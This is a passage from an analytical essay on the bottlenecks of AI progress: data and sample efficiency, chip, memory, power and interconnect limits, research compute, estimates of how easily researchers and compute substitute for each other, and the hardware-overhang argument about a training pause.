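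Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on compute. By some guesses, the companies use around 20% of their compute to generate data. They can now get more data by buying more chips, so the doubling test no longer cleanly separates compute from data.

### Sample efficiency

Patel argued in June 2026 that this expansion of the data explains most of the recent progress in AI, and that it is unclear whether models have become much better at learning from each example. As one piece of evidence, he cited an Epoch AI finding that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can train on a closed model's answers, but they cannot see its training settings or design details. Patel reasoned that catching up would take longer if such secrets drove progress.

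This inference has two weaknesses. First, the closed model's answers reflect everything that went into it, including its algorithms and compute. A student model trained on those answers gets part of the benefit of a better algorithm, even if its developers don't know the algorithm. Fast copying therefore shows that data can transfer an ability, but the ability may have come from something else. Second, competitors can learn methods from published research or discover them independently, so a short delay is compatible with rapid algorithmic progress. The argument is stronger against the narrower claim that secret methods give the leading companies a lasting advantage.

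His comparison with people is better evidence that models learn inefficiently. Someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. A model that trains on 10 to 100 trillion tokens processes 50,000 to 500,000 times as many.

One reply is that people also learn from what they see and touch, which Patel estimates would raise their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. He answers that people who are blind or deaf receive far less of this information and are just as intelligent. Another reply is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. Patel puts the human genome at about 3 GB, far too little to store a frontier model's parameters, and thinks evolution more likely produced good learning rules and goals.

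A third reply relies on larger models being more sample-efficient. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Patel puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, so perhaps models only need to grow. The Chinchilla formula allows a check. In a compute-optimal model, the loss due to limited size is about as large as the loss due to limited data. An infinitely large model would eliminate the first, so the second could roughly double without raising the total. With the corrected constants, this reduces the data required by a factor of

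2.05^(1/0.366) ≈ 7.

Patel gives a factor of about 10. Either factor is tiny compared with the gap in data efficiency between models and people. The formula describes training with one pass over the data and standard settings. Kim and colleagues show that developers can do better, but their improvement, a factor of 5.17, also leaves most of the gap.

Patel's doubt about recent progress in sample efficiency also fits his experiment with Han. If a recipe needs 3.7 times less compute and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same, it needs about √3.7, or 1.9, times fewer tokens. Sample efficiency would then have less than doubled in six years, although this result applies only to small models.

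This evidence suggests that data was the main source of past gains and that algorithms now have the most room for improvement. People learn much more efficiently than neural networks, so such learning is possible, but more web text would not reveal how it works.

Companies may not need that efficiency to make money. Patel points out that they can train a model once for a common task and spread the cost over billions of uses. For rarer tasks, Tom Davidson of Forethought told Transformer that he expects AI systems to help find a more efficient learning algorithm fairly quickly. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replied that much of the necessary data does not yet exist, because experts have never written down the skills involved. He expected that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC recorded and narrated their work, collecting enough data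 for a first attempt would take months, and the attempt would probably fail.

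## 2023–2026: chips, memory, power and experiments as limits

By 2026 AI companies were short of processors again. Chipmakers were selling more computing power than ever, but demand had grown even faster. Epoch AI measures AI chip sales in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia began selling in 2022. By its estimate, chipmakers sold about 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025 alone, more than twice as many as in 2022 and 2023 together.

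### Using up the spare capacity

In Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Steve Newman attributes much of the boom after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to capacity that already existed. Manufacturers were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and chip factories could switch to AI chips quickly. The hardware overhang therefore included factories as well as finished chips. Companies used it up by redirecting production, which they can do only once per factory.

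Epoch AI estimates from sales data that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, capacity grew a little under 200-fold between the beginning of 2022 and May 2026, when Newman published his claim that it had grown a thousandfold. Even the top of the interval gives less than 500-fold. Newman's figure may come from a chart of cumulative sales, which leaves out every chip sold before 2022 and so starts almost at zero. By September 2025, cumulative sales were already 355 times those of the first, incomplete quarter.

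His evidence for a shortage is stronger. Companies had expected to replace GPUs after three to five years, and the rent for an H100 had been falling. By May 2026 the rent was rising sharply, although the oldest H100s were nearly four years old. Companies would have little reason to pay more for old chips if they could get enough newer ones. AI providers were also tightening usage limits or starting to charge by use.

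Newman attributes the demand mainly to agents, AI systems that can work on a task for minutes or hours after a single request. A software engineer running several agents can use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year.

In 2009, processing power was scarce because a research group could not afford a computer that would train a large network in a reasonable time. In 2026, a leading company can train a model with a billion times the compute used for AlexNet, but processing power is still scarce because chips used for training cannot also serve paying customers.

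### Chips, electricity and money

Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia cover the longest period and show what the growth in computing power required. The totals below are calculated from Epoch's figures for each type of chip.

| Nvidia AI chips sold | Third quarter of 2022 | Third quarter of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 221,000 | 1.03 million | 4.7 times |
| Computing power, H100-equivalents | 74,000 | 2.4 million | 32 times |
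| Electric power at full load | 90 MW | 1,270 MW | 14 times |
| Estimated cost | $2.7 billion | $39 billion | 14 times |

Computing power per dollar and per watt only slightly more than doubled in three years, or about 1.3 times a year. Most of the growth therefore required more money and electricity. The chips that Nvidia sold in that quarter of 2025 need about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

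Single data centres show the same pattern. The record for computing capacity rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025 at a site Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that this record has doubled every seven months, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. Computing capacity therefore grew by a factor of 3.3 a year and power capacity by 2.3, so more efficient hardware contributed a factor of only about 1.4 a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had earlier found that the power needs and hardware costs of leading systems doubled about every year.

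OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. Two more years at that rate would require nine times as much power. Local opposition is one obstacle. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. Buyers spent roughly that much on Nvidia's AI chips in two quarters in late 2025, so cancellations have not yet stopped the expansion.

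Chip supply is still growing, but more slowly than in 2023. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold that year. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026 that it had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but its accounts did not yet include those sales.

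The shortage is worse in China, where export controls restrict access to advanced chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Memory may run short before processors do. Newman cites an analyst's forecast that AI would use more than half of the world's manufacturing capacity for DRAM (the usual type of working memory) in 2026 and 69% in 2027. If the 2027 figure is right, taking over all the remaining capacity would raise AI's supply by only 45%. Any further growth would need new factories or better memory chips. The forecast is second-hand, but Newman also reports rising laptop and phone prices, which are consistent with a shortage.

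### Waiting for memory

Processors' arithmetic has become faster much more quickly than their memory has. At its peak speeds, the GTX 280 of 2008 had to do about 7 FLOP for every byte it moved to keep its arithmetic units busy. Nvidia's B300, which accounted for more of the computing power sold in the third quarter of 2025 than any other chip, can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and read about 8 × 10¹² bytes per second from its memory. It therefore needs

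2.5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 310 FLOP per byte.

Suppose a B300 runs a dense language model with 100 billion parameters. At 2 bytes each, the parameters take up 200 GB of the chip's 288 GB of memory. To generate one token for one user, the chip has to read all of them and do about 2 FLOP with each:

- Reading the parameters takes 2 × 10¹¹ ÷ (8 × 10¹²) seconds, or 25 milliseconds.
- The arithmetic takes 2 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2.5 × 10¹⁵) seconds, or 0.08 milliseconds.

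The arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Memory bandwidth is the bottleneck by the doubling test, because doubling it would save 12.5 milliseconds per token, while doubling the speed of the arithmetic units would save at most 0.04 milliseconds.

Serving many users together helps, as batches do in training. With about 310 users, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the parameters. But the chip must also store the attention keys and values for each user's earlier text. If these take 1 GB per user, only 88 users fit in the remaining memory. Generating one token for each of the 88 users then takes 36 milliseconds of reading and 7 milliseconds of arithmetic, so reading from memory is still the limit.

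This problem affects ordinary training less because the chip processes thousands of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, however, the model has to generate its attempts one token at a time, so memory speed can limit an important part of training as well as the speed of responses to customers.

### Waiting for other chips

Links between chips become the limit when a laboratory divides training among very many chips. For example, it might train the same model on groups of eight B300s, where each group holds one copy of the model and each chip holds an eighth of the parameters. The groups process different portions of a batch and then average their gradients.

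Each chip holds gradients for 12.5 billion parameters, which take up 25 GB at 2 bytes each. The usual way of averaging requires the chip to send about twice that amount. Over a network link that carries 100 GB per second, this takes

2 × 25 ÷ 100 = 0.5 seconds.

If each chip sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 40% of its peak, a group does 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in that half second. At six operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train on about 6,700 tokens. A group with fewer tokens per update has to wait for the network, even if its chips can calculate and send data at the same time.

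With 100,000 chips, or 12,500 groups, a batch needs at least 83 million tokens to avoid this wait. GPT-3's batches had 3.2 million. Larger batches bring diminishing returns, so beyond some point extra chips hardly shorten the training run. Engineers can compress the gradients or divide each copy of the model among more chips, but chips that share a copy must exchange intermediate results in every layer, which requires much faster links.

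### Compute for experiments

Laboratories also need chips to test which ideas work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You that 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% went to experiments, including training runs that did not directly produce a released model. Other studies found similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an open family of models.

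Estimates of training compute usually count only the final run, so they leave out most of the compute a laboratory needs to develop a model. Small experiments cannot replace all the large ones, because some methods show their full benefit only at large scale.

More researchers, or AI systems doing the same work, might make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing experiments more carefully, stopping bad ones early, or learning more from small ones. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and a laboratory responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2.

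Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for combining the inputs. With equal weights, it is

research output = (½Kˢ + ½Lˢ)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

K is the compute for experiments, L is the research labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Both inputs start at 1. If labour rises tenfold and compute stays fixed, an elasticity of 0.5 gives s = −1 and an output of

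1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.8.

At an elasticity of 2, s is 0.5 and the output is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² ≈ 4.3. The difference grows with the amount of labour:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

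If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, the two are complements, and a fixed supply of compute caps research output. If it is 1 or above, adding labour can raise output without limit.

### Two models and two answers

Whitfill and Wu measured how the ratio of compute to staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. From this they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that researchers and compute can easily replace each other.

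They then measured compute in near-frontier experiments rather than FLOP. This may be the better measure because an experiment close in size to the largest models takes more compute as those models grow. With this change, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

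The estimates differ because they use different second inputs, compute and near-frontier experiments, whose prices moved in opposite directions. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories shifted their spending towards it, as they would if it could replace researchers. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, which suggests that researchers could not do without them.

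Some evidence counts against the higher estimate. If only the amount of compute mattered, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result, but it changed it completely. However, the lower estimate relies on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. You's estimate for the same company and year implies a ratio of nine to one. Using the wrong ratio could bias both estimates, but only if the true ratio changed over time.

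The study has only 27 yearly observations from four companies, too few to settle the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, call its findings inconclusive.

### Davidson's case against a hard limit

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute would probably not stop AI systems from rapidly improving AI software, at least at first. The opposing argument relies on studies of other industries, such as one that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. If AI research were similar, even unlimited labour could make software progress only about six times faster.

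Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research:

- The industrial studies typically covered changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, but automated research could increase labour many thousandfold.
- They measured the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones.
- Over longer periods, companies reorganise production around the input they have most of, and fast AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.
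- Better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments of a given capability on the same chips.
- Researchers can look for improvements that need few large experiments, so a shortage of compute would have to block every route.

One objection is that better algorithms do not increase the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that laboratories can extrapolate from smaller tests. But much of the measured progress may have come from using existing methods at larger scale, so the evidence does not show that researchers would keep finding improvements at the same rate if training compute stopped growing.

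He finds it implausible that unlimited, extremely capable AI researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. From this he infers an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling on the speedup at 32-fold or higher. He gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in less than a year.

The 32-fold ceiling depends heavily on weighting labour and compute equally. If a company minimises its costs, the weights should match its spending on each input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute made up the rest, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.83 would be about 8-fold, below the level that Davidson considers implausible. Either his intuition about the maximum speed is too high or the elasticity is closer to 1 than this lower bound.

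### Measuring the feedback from AI research

Cunningham and colleagues tried to avoid relying on the unknown elasticity by asking how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next one. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimated from historical data that a 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points, and that 1% more research effort eventually produces about 1% more efficiency.

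For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, the gain of 0.065 points must raise research effort by more than 1%. Each full point must therefore raise it by about 15%. The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is

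4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9% per point.

The fourfold figure is a self-assessment and probably too high. It also measures people's productivity, and research output would rise less if compute limited experiments. The 9% figure, however, is an average over more than a year, and the benefit per point has probably been increasing. The calculation suggests that AI research could not yet accelerate on its own in 2026, but it does not show how close AI research was to doing so.

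Tadepalli modelled the same kind of feedback in October 2026 but deliberately left out limits on training and experiment compute. The model therefore describes when AI labour can replace human labour, but not whether there would be enough chips to test the AI's ideas.

Better evidence would have to come from the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This applies the doubling test to research instead of to a single model. A company could also randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets, but that would be expensive.

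### Would a pause build up an overhang?

Some opponents of a pause in training larger models argue that it would create a new hardware overhang. If chipmakers kept selling chips during the pause, companies could train much larger models as soon as it ended. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, a two-year pause would leave nine times as much compute, and the largest training run could grow ninefold in one step. Governments and the public would have less time to respond to each increase in capability.

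The pause alone would not make the model at the end of those two years more powerful, because without it developers could already have been training on the additional chips. The risk is that progress would be delayed and then more abrupt, so the argument matters most to people who think sudden changes are more dangerous than early ones.

One reply is that investment would slow during the pause, because companies buy chips partly in the expectation that larger models will earn more money. If the stock of chips grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would rise 2.25-fold in two years instead of ninefold. The shortage of 2026 weakens this reply, because demand for existing models would give companies a reason to keep buying chips. But that demand would also keep the new chips busy, so a company would have to give up revenue from customers to move them to a giant training run.

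Another reply is that developers need experience at each scale, because the problems of very large training runs are hard to predict from smaller ones. OpenAI made GPT-3 about three times too large for its training compute after experiments with much smaller models had suggested the wrong balance between parameters and text. A laboratory might therefore need intermediate runs before it could use nine times as much compute well. But with the chips already installed, a run with three times the old compute would take only a third as long as one with nine times. The need for experience would therefore spread out the jump in compute, perhaps over months rather than years.

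The effect also depends on what the pause covers. If laboratories could continue small experiments, they might accumulate methods that help only in larger runs, which would add to the jump when the pause ended. Cunningham and colleagues describe a simple model in which better algorithms stop helping until training compute catches up. But they also suggest that researchers have developed methods for large scales because companies kept increasing compute. If training runs stayed the same size, researchers would have less reason to look for such methods and no way to test them at full scale. A pause that also limited chip purchases would leave less new hardware available when it ended.
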